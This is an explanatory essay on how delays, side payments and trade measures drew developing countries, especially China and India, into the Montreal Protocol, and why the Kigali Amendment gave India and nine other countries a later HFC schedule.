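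Donors offer time even though cash is much cheaper because a delay needs no budget and its harm is spread over decades and many countries, including some that had no part in the bargain. Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, an account of research by Ethan Kapstein, lists among the conditions for success that the payment must not be too costly politically or economically. The government receiving the offer may also prefer a delay because donors can pay cash late, as they did with their early contributions to the Multilateral Fund.

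Donors can still pay a country to comply before its extended deadline. In *Proteção da camada de ozônio*, Munasinghe and King, both then at the World Bank, argued that financial incentives could bring developing countries into line with the Montreal Protocol sooner.

### Paying states to join

Economists who study treaties ask how many states will join without any inducement. In *Environment and Statecraft*, which draws on more than three hundred treaties, Barrett (2005) argues that a treaty must change governments' incentives both to take part and to comply, because otherwise they still have reasons not to do what it requires.

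The basic model starts from a "stable" group, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Among the 20 similar countries, where giving up the gas costs a country 5 units a year and brings every country 1, a group of six is stable. Each member receives 6 and pays 5, so it gains 1. If one left, the other five would only break even and might as well stop, in which case the leaver would lose its gain. A seventh country has no reason to join, because it receives 6 by staying out and would gain only 2 as a member. So six countries give up the gas, and the other fourteen gain more than they do.

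The six members could pay a seventh country to join. Its participation would give the six a combined 6 units a year and cost the seventh 4, so a payment of 5 would leave everyone better off. But an existing member may then leave and wait for an offer of its own. In some models, total emissions end up higher than if the members had ruled out payments to outsiders from the start.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, found that differences in the cost of cutting pollution did little to enlarge cooperation, even with side payments. When countries instead differed in how much the pollution harmed them, side payments could buy more cooperation, and the greater the difference, the more they could buy. Countries that suffer most have a reason to pay those that suffer least. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World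 Politics*, argue that cooperation between states will generally be inefficient if they cannot make any side payments.

These models don't describe grace periods well. A cash payment gives the new member part of the other members' gain, whereas a grace period reduces what the new member contributes, so the others have less gain to share during the delay. Unless costs fall, the new member also has no more reason to comply when the delay ends than it had before. Barrett's *The theory of international environmental agreements* (2005) covers side payments alongside other means of holding a treaty together, including trade restrictions and linking the treaty to other issues.

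The ozone experience applies only partly to other treaties. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, reported his view that the negotiators of the Kyoto climate agreement were wrong to copy features of the Montreal Protocol. The ratio of benefits to costs was more debatable for climate than for ozone, and large side payments were not feasible.

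### Asking for more time

A country may use its grace period to build up the industry and then bargain again. If the rates in the formula stay the same, Ostrana will have as much reason to wait in year 10 as it had in year 0, and will want another ten years. It will also be in a stronger bargaining position. At 8 per cent growth its industry will have more than doubled, so its departure would do the others more than twice as much harm, and more companies and workers at home will depend on the old gas.

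A country is likely to end a delay voluntarily only if the rates that make waiting worthwhile change. Prices of substitutes may stop falling, growth may overtake the benefits of waiting, or the old gas may become scarce and expensive. Development Alternatives expected CFC prices to rise as plants closed around the world, but producers were still allowed to supply developing countries, and bulk prices there had not risen by 2005. Measures that made the grace period easier, such as this one, also weakened the pressure to end it. India's HFC negotiators hoped for a different change, the expiry of patents on newer substitutes.

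The objection also has a legal reply. In 1987 a developing country that refused to agree remained free of limits. Once a country is a party, the limits take effect on the agreed date unless the other parties consent to change it. They have sometimes made a date earlier, as with HCFCs, and have so far refused to defer the Kigali freeze for India and the other countries with later dates. Ostrana can still threaten to withdraw, but growth may have made withdrawal more damaging. If its factories export, they could lose customers because of the trade measures or rules such as the European Union's limits on the gases allowed in cooling equipment. This reply is weaker for a country with a very large home market, which can withdraw and still sell most of what it makes.

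### Believing the promise

Other states can hold back cash until a country acts, for example by paying each time a factory converts. A grace period benefits the country before it has done anything, so the other states must rely on a promise that a later government will have to keep. *Financial Transfers*, a study from the New Zealand research institute Motu, models payments to countries that would not otherwise join a climate club, including payments made in advance. It assumes that a country that joins will then cut its emissions as far as is efficient, but that is the point in dispute with a grace period.

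With 8 per cent growth and prices falling 5 per cent a year, Ostrana's conversion bill in year 10 will be 135, in that year's money. Leaving aside the benefit of continuing to use the old gas, Ostrana will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than 135. If the Fund pays 100 of the bill, a penalty of just over 35 is enough. A delay and later funding therefore work better together than either does alone, because the delay makes joining attractive and the funding makes it cheaper to comply.

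Duties during the grace period also make a country's promise to stop later more believable. The reports required by the Montreal Protocol show whether a country's use is rising, and the 1995 ban on new capacity for CFCs and halons slowed the growth in the eventual cost of stopping. If Ostrana is building plants that will take twenty years to pay for themselves, the other countries can see that it does not expect to stop in ten years.

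A broken promise also does less damage if the country would otherwise have stayed out of the treaty. During the delay Ostrana uses gas that it would have used anyway, and if it then refuses to stop, the other states are roughly where they would have been if it had never joined. But they lose any money they have paid, and other recipients may follow Ostrana's example.

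## Did the delay bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol?

The delay alone did not bring them in. The Protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply when it opened for signature on 16 September 1987, but China joined only on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. In the meantime, developed countries had agreed to pay for the change to other gases, and the restrictions on trade with outsiders had begun to take effect. Scholars disagree about which of these mattered most.

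The dates come from the United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, the official register of who joined the treaty and when. Other accounts give different dates. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, has China and India signing on consecutive days in June 1990, but neither ever signed. A state that did not sign in time can still join later, by "accession". DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, puts Brazil's entry in 1992, but Brazil joined in March 1990. The 1992 date probably belongs to the London Amendment, which Brazil accepted that October according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010). The correct date matters because it shows that Brazil joined before the Multilateral Fund existed.

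### Who joined before there was any money

In 1987 developing countries got the delay and little else of value. Pfluger writes that many of them saw the offer of technical help as little more than a promise. Eight developing countries signed on the first day, including Mexico, Egypt and Kenya. Signing did not bind them, and two of the eight ratified years later, Togo in 1991 and Senegal in 1993.

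The table shows the number of developing countries that joined in each year ending 30 June, using the register's dates. It leaves out South Africa, the successor states of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and Ghana, which joined in 1989 according to UNEP and in 1992 according to the register.

| Year to 30 June | Developing countries joining | Among them | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
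| 1988 | 1 | Mexico | Protocol agreed, with the ten-year delay |
| 1989 | 10 | Egypt, Nigeria, Venezuela | Protocol in force |
| 1990 | 16 | Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil | Parties stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| 1991 | 9 | Argentina, Iran, China | Fund starts work |
| 1992 | 9 | South Korea, India, Indonesia | List of products containing the gases takes effect |
| 1993 | 35 | Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Peru | London Amendment in force; parties stop exporting CFCs and halons to non-parties |

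Twenty-seven developing countries had joined by the time the parties met in London in June 1990 and created the Fund. Some of them used a lot of CFCs, and one of them, Brazil, was among the countries whose growth most worried the negotiators. The delay was either enough to bring these 27 in or not needed. DeSombre notes that Mexico and Venezuela showed an early interest in phasing out on the developed countries' timetable, which suggests that they would have joined without the delay.

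The 27 are weaker evidence for the delay's effect than they look, because some had other reasons to join. Governments were already discussing a fund in 1989, so some of the countries that joined that year or the next may have expected money to follow, and joining gave them a vote on the terms in London. For small countries that imported all their CFCs, DeSombre points out, membership was also the obvious way to keep their supply.

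Most developing countries stayed out. The delay made joining easier, but it gave them no reason to hurry. Its dates were fixed, so a country outside the treaty was as free of limits until July 1999 as one inside it.

### Why China and India held back

China and India objected to paying to protect the ozone layer, but neither government rejected the aim. UNEP's table shows that China joined the 1985 Vienna Convention, which required no cuts, in September 1989, almost two years before it accepted the Protocol. India joined the convention in March 1991, fifteen months before it joined the Protocol.

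Developed countries used roughly 20 times as much CFC per person as developing countries. India and China argued that the countries that had caused the problem should pay to solve it. A delay does not meet this objection, because the same country still pays, only later. In 1987, no one could be sure how much the cost would fall. DeSombre reports that DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986. Many of the substitutes that followed cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced.

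Indian officials also feared that India, which had made the old chemicals at home, would have to import the new ones from the companies in developed countries that owned them. They wanted the technology to make the new chemicals, but the companies were reluctant to hand it over because of their patents. A ten-year grace period would have delayed India's dependence on imports but not prevented it.

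Both countries had been investing in CFC production, and by 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four. An official of China's environment agency admitted that a fifth of the people harmed by a damaged ozone layer would be Chinese, but said that the demand for modernisation was irresistible and that production would go on.

This growth gave the two countries their bargaining power. Pfluger repeats a projection from the time that rising use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 baseline of CFC production, even if all four kept to the rules for developing countries. As a rough check, the four had about 2.3 billion people in 1990, so under the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms a head they could lawfully have used about 700,000 tonnes a year. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, gives world consumption of ozone-depleting substances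 in 1986 as 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the damage they do. The four countries could therefore have reached about 60 per cent of that total, or somewhat more as their populations grew. That is short of a doubling, but it could still have cancelled the entire saving of about half a million tonnes a year from the 1987 text, which required developed countries to halve their CFC use.

The delay therefore had a drawback for the countries that offered it even if it worked, because it let China and India join and still increase their use of ozone-depleting substances to several times the earlier level. The developed countries also wanted them to limit that increase, and only money could get them to do so.

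### What London added

In 1989 China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund. China held that industrialised countries should pay for all of it and supply substitutes "free of charge". According to DeSombre, the United States at first opposed a fund because it feared setting a precedent for other environmental problems. The parties agreed on one in June 1990, with wording meant to show that it set no precedent.

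The Multilateral Fund covers only the extra cost of compliance. If a foam factory in Ostrana must spend $300,000 on new machinery anyway, and machinery for a safer gas costs $500,000, the Fund covers the $200,000 difference. It has paid for new equipment, the closure of chemical plants, the training of repair workers and the government offices that run the programme.

Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, reports early estimates that China would need US$1.4 billion and India almost US$2 billion. Donors set the Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, at US$160 million, and China and India made their ratification conditional on an increase to US$240 million. The extra US$80 million was about 2 per cent of their combined estimated need. Most of what they accepted in London was therefore a promise that donors would refill the Fund later.

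Developing countries had some control over how the Multilateral Fund spent its money. Seven of them sit on its Executive Committee with seven developed countries. If the committee cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. DeSombre thinks this rule helped to persuade each side that the other could not dictate the spending.

The parties made a similar change to the Protocol's own voting rules, which affected the value of the delay. The parties can tighten an existing schedule by a vote that binds even those who vote against it. Under the 1987 rules, such a vote needed two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption, and most of that consumption was in developed countries. Because the developing countries' dates were set ten years after the ordinary ones, a vote to bring the ordinary dates forward could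 have brought theirs forward too. From London on, the delay was still ten years, but such a vote also needed the agreement of a majority of the developing countries.

The duties became heavier at the same time, as a 50 per cent cut in CFCs became a complete phase-out. China and India refused the lighter duties in 1987, when they came without funding, and accepted the heavier ones after 1990, when they came with it. The ten-year delay was the same in both cases, which is the best evidence that it did not decide whether they joined.

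By early 1999 developed countries had paid more than US$847 million into the Fund, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. By 2010 the Fund had provided more than US$2.5 billion. China had received US$851 million by July 2009, about a third of the total.

### How the trade measures worked

The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. The 1987 text banned imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties and, from 1993, barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting these gases to non-parties. Developed countries could still export to non-parties, but had to count the shipments as their own consumption. The London Amendment extended the export ban to all parties.

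A second set of rules required the parties to list products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of them from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. According to the register, the list took effect on 27 May 1992 for every party except Singapore, which accepted only part of it at first. A country still outside the treaty in May 1993 would therefore have lost its sales of CFC refrigerators to every party that had accepted the list. Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and give no new subsidies or credits for such exports. A non-party could avoid the trade bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

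Measures like these have a stronger effect as more countries join. In the earlier example of 20 similar countries, Ostrana loses a net 4 units a year by joining. Suppose that trade in the gas and in goods containing it is worth 0.5 units a year with each partner, and that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If 13 of the other 19 countries have joined, Ostrana gets 6.5 units from trade as a member and 3 as an outsider. The difference of 3.5 is less than the 4 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. If 14 have joined, the difference is 4.5 and Ostrana joins.

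A grace period lowers that threshold. Ostrana gives up nothing during the delay, so it joins once most of its trading partners are members, which happens at 10. The end of the delay is less of a problem than it was without trade measures, because once the others have joined, Ostrana would save 4 a year by leaving but lose 9.5 in trade. The delay gets countries to join early and the trade measures keep them in, so the two are more effective together than either would be alone.

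Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reach a more cautious result from simple theory. They find that linking trade to the supply of a shared good at best creates a coordination game, in which a country benefits from joining only if enough others join. If too few join at the start, the rest have no reason to follow. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the United States, Japan and the European Community were members from the beginning.

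DeSombre argues that China and India could make their own CFCs and supply other countries that stayed out of the protocol, so a second trading bloc might have formed. Both could also rely on large home markets. On this argument, the trade measures would have worked on small importers but not on the two countries that mattered most.

### Exporters in China, workshops in India

China and India received the same offer, but China accepted it a year earlier and with much less hesitation. Pfluger attributes the difference to their industries and the politics around them.

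| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using the gases | Identifiable, with a close relationship to government | Two-thirds of users in small or informal firms |
| Exports of goods | Large, especially in refrigeration | Small |
| Environment agency | Saw the Fund as a way to grow | Expected costly and unpopular work |
| Scientists | Pressed for action and helped get observers sent to talks in 1986 | Preferred to work on local pollution |

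China had opened its economy to foreign trade in the late 1970s, and its refrigeration companies earned substantial revenue abroad. Staying out of the Protocol would have closed those foreign markets to them, even if China had kept making CFCs for itself. Other Chinese users, such as foam makers, sold mostly at home and had no customers pressing them to change, so their incentive to change came from the Fund.

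India exported few goods that the import ban would have caught. Many of its users of the gases were workshops with thin profits that feared the phase-out would bankrupt them, and the government did not know how to find them all. A fund that pays project by project works best with large factories that can fill in an application, so it was worth less to India than to China per tonne of gas used. Down To Earth reported that by about 1997 India had received roughly US$40 million of the US$570 million the Fund had allocated.

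India was slower to join than China, which suggests that its government cared more about who paid, and about its independence from foreign suppliers, than about the delay. If the delay had been the main attraction, India should have been keener than China, because extra years help small firms most. They can wait for old equipment to wear out instead of borrowing to replace it. Accepting money from developed countries was also controversial in India. Maneka Gandhi, the environment minister who helped win the financial terms, faced criticism at home for not getting more.

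India did have one export to protect. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reports that four Indian companies made and exported CFCs. From 1990 no party could buy from them while India stayed out, so they lost another possible customer whenever a country joined. Pfluger also thinks India joined partly to avoid sanctions. India acceded 23 days after the list of banned products took effect, although the timing may be a coincidence.

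### Money, trade or time

DeSombre, who had earlier studied the Fund with Joanne Kauffman, makes the clearest argument that money was decisive. She argues that most developing countries did not join in the almost three years when only the delay was on offer, and that trade measures could not influence the large producers, who joined once the Fund was created. Tieszen also cites Zhao and Ortolano's finding that Chinese ministries had agreed to stay out until the treaty guaranteed aid. Zhao and Ortolano called the Fund China's "dominant incentive". China and India each accepted the Protocol and the London Amendment on the same day, so neither was ever bound by a version without the Fund.

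China joined almost a year after London, not "immediately" as DeSombre writes, and India took two years. What governments said in the negotiations is also poor evidence of what they would have accepted. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* models the position of the parties in 1990, when a group that already cooperated wanted to bring in countries that would not act without rewards or threats. Adverse selection arises because these outsiders know their own costs better than the members do and, like Ostrana, have a reason to appear unwilling. The money India received can hardly explain why it stayed in the treaty, since by mid-1995 it had received only just over US$10 million of an expected US$2 billion.

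Barrett gives more weight to the trade measures. According to Pfluger, he thinks side payments will probably work only alongside effective threats. The best support for this view is the number of countries that joined around the deadline. In the two years after the Fund was agreed, 18 developing countries joined, fewer than in the two years before. Another 35 joined in the next twelve months, as the ban on exports to non-parties approached and took effect. Most were small countries that used little of the gases and could expect little money, but needed CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners they already had.

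Even so, funding also became more certain in the same twelve months, because the London Amendment came into force in August 1992 and the parties made the Fund permanent that November. The surge in membership also came after China and India had joined. The trade measures probably persuaded importing countries to join, but the surge doesn't show whether they persuaded producing countries.

The third and most plausible reading is that the delay was necessary but not sufficient. Without it, a country joining in mid-1991 would have had to return to its 1986 level of consumption at once, which would have meant halving its use if that had grown by 15 per cent a year. The Fund could not have paid for so sudden a change with US$240 million. DeSombre thinks the delay failed as an inducement, but she also says that the Protocol would not have been politically possible without it. When the Chinese and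 Indian delegations drafted terms for developing countries in 1990, they still included a grace period of about ten years, along with funding and technology.

Whether the delay was necessary depends on how much the donors were willing to spend. China and India might have accepted an earlier freeze in return for a much larger fund. Nobody offered them a version of the treaty with money and no delay, so nobody knows how much they would have asked for.

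### What the statistics can detect

Economists have compared many countries to explain which ones ratified the Protocol and when. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) used a correlated probit model to estimate how each characteristic of a country changes the probability that it ratifies. The model also allows one country's choice to depend on the choices of others, as it would under free riding or trade pressure. The study rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. Most governments seem to have decided without regard to what others did.

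This counts somewhat against the trade explanation but doesn't rule it out. The pressure from the trade measures depended on how many countries had joined in total and on where a country bought its CFCs, and its largest trading partners may have been neither its suppliers nor the last to join. The result on free riding fits the delay explanation fairly well, because a developing country could free-ride as a member until 1999 and so didn't need to stay out to do it. But the same result would appear if governments cared about the ozone layer.

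Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used data on when countries ratified the Protocol, not just whether they did. In his model, governments choose in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Each new member may speed up other countries' ratification, as trade measures should, or slow it down, as free riding should. Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect from a single set of ratification dates for the Protocol, and did the same for European trade agreements and German investment treaties. The method can help separate free riding from trade pressure, but it is much less suited to measuring the effect of the delay. All developing countries had the delay from the start, and its effect would be mixed up with everything else that made membership attractive.

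Researchers also dispute whether the first members needed any inducement. Murdoch and Sandler argued in 1997 that richer countries had cut their CFC emissions before the Protocol took effect, almost in proportion to their national income, and that its first targets required little more than they would have done voluntarily. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. In reply, Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended the figures as the ones policymakers had at the time. If Murdoch and Sandler are right, the treaty's early success with rich countries is little evidence of how to bring in reluctant ones.

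None of these studies can isolate the effect of the delay. That would require comparing similar countries that received different delays, or received them at different times, but the Protocol offered the same ten-year delay to every developing country below the limit from the start. The four developing countries that the parties put outside Article 5 in 1991 can't serve as a comparison, because all of them had already joined.

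## Why did the Kigali Amendment give India and nine other countries a later schedule?

The Montreal Protocol had offered every qualifying developing country the same ten-year delay. When the parties brought HFCs into the Protocol at Kigali on 15 October 2016, they gave developing countries two timetables. Kigali Group 1, which includes China, Brazil, South Africa and most other Article 5 parties, had to freeze HFC consumption in 2024, and Group 2 must do so in 2028. Group 2 has ten members: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

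The parties listed the ten countries by name instead of setting a test for membership, such as the original Article 5's consumption limit of 0.3 kilograms per head, so the reasons for the later schedule have to come from the negotiations.

### The four schedules

The parties also split the developed countries into two groups. The table shows the most a country may consume, as a percentage of its baseline.

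| | Most non-Article 5 parties | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Kigali Group 1 | Kigali Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC consumption in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | none | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| Steps | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 |
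| End point | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The baseline includes a share of HCFCs because many countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs, and a baseline of HFCs alone would have left too little room for those that had yet to switch. Suppose Ostrana, a developing country, has average HFC consumption of 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in its baseline years and an HCFC baseline of 6 million. It adds 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline to its average HFC consumption, which gives an HFC baseline of 13.9 million tonnes. With the 15 per cent that most developed countries add, the baseline would be 10.9 million.

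Because the limits are based on warming effect rather than weight, a country can also meet them by switching to a gas that causes less warming. The *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) lists the warming effect of R-404A, long the main refrigerant in lorries, as 3,922 times that of carbon dioxide, and that of one common replacement as 2,140 times. A company that switches to the replacement uses 45 per cent less of its country's allowance for each tonne it buys.

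Between 2028 and 2046, a Group 1 country could consume a total of 12.8 times its own annual baseline, and a Group 2 country 16 times. Group 2 also makes most of its cuts at the end. Its limit falls from 70 per cent of the baseline to 15 per cent in 2047, whereas the largest single cut for Group 1 is 30 percentage points.

### From refusal to an opening offer

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. China and India opposed the idea together for four years, arguing that a treaty on the ozone layer had no authority over gases that do not deplete ozone. *Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) traces how their positions diverged. In talks with the United States in June 2013, China agreed to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. Three months later India agreed only to consider it, and at the next meeting of the parties its delegation opposed discussing the subject. China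 had until then supported about half of what India said in the negotiations, but it supported none of it at that meeting.

India's position changed after Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014. That July, American officials linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate change, and in September India accepted that the Protocol should control HFCs. Yang's interviewees said that Indian companies and officials were less worried about foreign pressure than about being left behind in markets, technology and funding once China had moved. So India agreed to negotiate before anyone had offered it a later schedule, and how much time it would get was still undecided.

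In its opening offer, in April 2015, India proposed that developing countries take 2028–2030 as their baseline, freeze HFC use in 2031 and finish the phase-down by 2050. Developed countries would pay the full cost of conversion, not just the extra cost that the Multilateral Fund normally covers.

By July 2016, when the parties met in Vienna, there were several competing sets of dates for developing countries. The Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy policy organisation, compiled them from press and think-tank reports.

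| Proposed by | Baseline | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| EU, United States, Japan and other developed countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 |
| Latin American countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 |
| Pacific island countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 |
| China | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 |
| Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 |
| Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 |
| *Agreed in October for Group 1* | 2020–2022 | 2024 |
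| *Agreed in October for Group 2* | 2024–2026 | 2028 |

The Group 2 dates are exactly those the Gulf states had proposed three months earlier. India accepted a baseline four years earlier and a freeze three years earlier than it had sought, and Iran accepted a freeze one year earlier. Pakistan got a later freeze than it had asked for. India moved towards dates that others had already proposed, although people often describe the later schedule as a concession to India.

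### What India traded

A few days before the Kigali meeting, India said it would accept the 2024–2026 baseline if developed countries cut their HFC use by 70 per cent by 2027 instead of 2030 and provided more money and technology, according to Down To Earth. Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* reported that India and other developing countries wanted developed countries to leave HCFCs out of their baselines. India also asked for six years between the baseline and the freeze, the same interval that developed countries had between their baseline and first limit.

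The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that on the Tuesday of the talks, Kuwait, speaking for the developing countries, proposed two baselines, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. China explained that the developing countries' positions were too far apart for a single date and that each country could choose the baseline that suited it. Canada complained that it could not judge the climate effect without knowing which countries would choose which baseline. The EU was willing to consider the idea but wanted details.

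By Thursday night the main working group had adjourned without discussing some critical issues, and many delegates had lost hope. That day India announced that its manufacturers would capture and burn HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, at their own expense. HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and India expected to avoid emissions equivalent to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 15 years. On Friday John Kerry, the American secretary of state, met India's environment minister, Anil Dave. Down To Earth credits their meeting with settling the terms. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions several high-level meetings that morning and an informal group that put the package together in the evening.

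| What India asked for | What it got |
|---|---|
| Developed countries cut by 70% by 2027 | The same cut by 2029 |
| No HCFCs in developed countries' baselines | 15% of their HCFC baseline, or 25% for five countries |
| Six years between baseline and freeze | Two years |
| Full cost of conversion | Extra cost only, but with a longer list of eligible items |
| A separate schedule from China | A separate schedule from China |

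The longer list includes patent fees, profits lost when a chemical plant closes and compensation for its workers. India got everything it wanted only on the last line. Down To Earth, which writes about the talks from India's side, presents the deeper cuts by developed countries as a return for India's flexibility. The evidence for that is modest, because the date for the 70 per cent cut moved only one year, from 2030 to 2029. Down To Earth also credits the HFC-23 pledge with pushing the United States and China to accept controls on the gas from 2020. The two countries did propose the 2020 date the day after the announcement, but several proposals made before the meeting already included controls on HFC-23.

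Funding was harder to settle. Russia wanted contributions for HFC projects to be voluntary. The EU replied that many countries had agreed to an amendment only on condition of additional funds, and Russia withdrew its text after recording its objections.

Giving one state extra time also encouraged others to ask for it. After the developing countries proposed two baselines, Russia and Belarus led a demand for a second baseline among developed countries, and five countries got it. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted a freeze in 2025, but they accepted 2024 and had their preference recorded in the meeting's report.

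The second group nevertheless allowed other developing countries to start earlier. Latin American, African and island countries would have liked to start before 2024, but accepted that year so that there would be no more than two groups of developing countries. With a single group, they would have had to persuade India, Iran and the Gulf states to start several years earlier, or wait for them. Developed countries had a similar reason to agree. China then accounted for about 60 per cent of the world's HFC production and 25 per cent of its consumption, and India for less than 3 per cent of each, so a Chinese freeze in 2024 was valuable even if India did not freeze until 2028.

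### Why China moved and India waited

Yang's explanation resembles Pfluger's for the 1990s, when China's exporters had more reason than India's workshops to join the Protocol. Yang observed the Protocol's meetings from 2017 to 2019 and interviewed delegates, scientists, companies and campaigners, most of whom had taken part throughout the HFC negotiations. Yang argues that exporters adapt early to foreign rules, while companies that sell at home can wait for their own government to act. Yang adds that the political system affects how far a government can depart from what its companies want.

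China's manufacturers depended on foreign customers. Home sales of air conditioners and refrigerators had levelled off in the cities by 2008 and in the countryside by 2012, so manufacturers turned to richer markets abroad. The EU banned HFC-134a from the air conditioning of new car models in 2011. Most of the large chemical companies had begun to work with foreign patent holders before the talks with the United States in 2013, and three joint ventures were in production before Kigali. Appliance makers used money from the Multilateral Fund to convert factories from HCFCs straight to propane (R-290), and by 2015 they had capacity for 4 to 5 million propane air conditioners.

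Chinese industry wanted more time than it got. Yang compared five reports that Chinese research bodies and trade associations wrote between 2013 and 2016, and found that three industries that made up 71 per cent of HFC volume preferred a freeze between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024. The government accepted a freeze in 2024. One scientist told Yang that Chinese experts had known the 2013 change of policy was coming, but had not expected it so soon or "in such radical form".

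India's HFC industry was smaller and sold mainly at home. SRF, the country's largest producer, expected the domestic market to grow by 10 to 12 per cent a year. It tripled its HFC capacity in 2014, while the government was deciding whether to accept controls. Indian producers did not start work on newer substitutes until 2016. Foreign companies such as Daikin and Samsung held more than half of the market for room air conditioners, and each chose its own refrigerant.

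The Indian government consulted widely. The air-conditioning trade association wanted to delay the change as long as possible. Two research groups, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water and The Energy and Resources Institute, supported the 2031 freeze. A third, the Centre for Science and Environment, wanted faster cuts and natural substitutes such as propane. Between 2014 and 2016, Indian organisations produced about four times as many events and papers at the Protocol's meetings as Chinese organisations did. Yang concludes that the final dates fell between those that India's industry and its campaigners wanted.

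This account explains well why the two governments began so far apart. It explains the dates less well, since the Gulf states had proposed the same ones without any Indian consultation. It also compares two countries that differ in both industry and political system, so it cannot show which difference mattered more. All of the fieldwork took place after Kigali, when the interviewees knew the outcome.

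This explanation also does not extend easily to other countries. Most African and Latin American countries export few air conditioners, yet they wanted an early freeze. They probably had less to lose, because they had no HFC factories to protect. India and China were the only developing countries that made HFCs, according to Arunabha Ghosh and Vaibhav Chaturvedi of CEEW, who defended India's position in The Hindu.

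### Growth and cost

Ghosh and Chaturvedi mainly argue that India's market was about to grow rapidly. CEEW expected India's use of HFCs to pick up only after 2025, and China's to grow fastest between 2015 and 2030. A baseline of 2020–2022 would have fixed India's allowance before most of its growth. They also cite a CEEW and IIASA study that estimated the cost to India's whole economy between 2015 and 2050 at €12 billion under the Indian proposal and €34 billion under the North American one.

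The Protocol's technical panel found the Indian proposal much more expensive, but its estimate and the Indian study's measure different things. The panel estimated what donors would pay to convert factories in all developing countries. The Indian study covers only India and includes costs to Indian companies and consumers, such as more expensive gas. If both are right, a delay was cheaper for India and more expensive for the donors, which would explain why they disagreed about it. Two features of the Indian study also affect the gap of €22 billion. Its figures are not discounted, and it leaves out costs after 2050, which is when part of the cost of a later phase-down would fall.

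### Patents

Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are a newer family of refrigerants with very little warming effect. The American companies Honeywell and DuPont developed them and held the patents. HFO-1234yf, which replaces the usual HFC in car air conditioners, cost four to ten times as much. According to Down To Earth, the patents were due to lapse in India in 2026 and 2028, and India "deliberately chose" its baseline to match. Yang gives a range of 2025 to 2029 and calls this the industry's bottom line.

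Patents help to explain why India found 2028 acceptable after asking for 2031, but not why it needed four years more than China. Group 2 must freeze in 2028 but make no cut until 2032, by which time the patents should have expired. However, China also relied on Western technology, and it accepted the earlier date. Its companies had dealt with the patents by forming partnerships with the owners. HFO-1234yf is also used mainly in cars. For room air conditioners the practical choices were propane and R-32, an HFC with a weaker warming effect, and the Japanese manufacturer Daikin had given others free use of some of its R-32 patents. CEEW itself estimated shortly before Kigali that HFO-1234yf would in the long run cost three times as much as the old gas, not seven or eight times as the trade associations said.

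### Heat

The Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing of July 2026 attributes the later schedule of the ten Group 2 countries to their high temperatures. Some substitutes cool less well in very hot weather. A room in a hot country may also need a larger machine, which makes it harder to stay within the safety limits on flammable gases such as propane.

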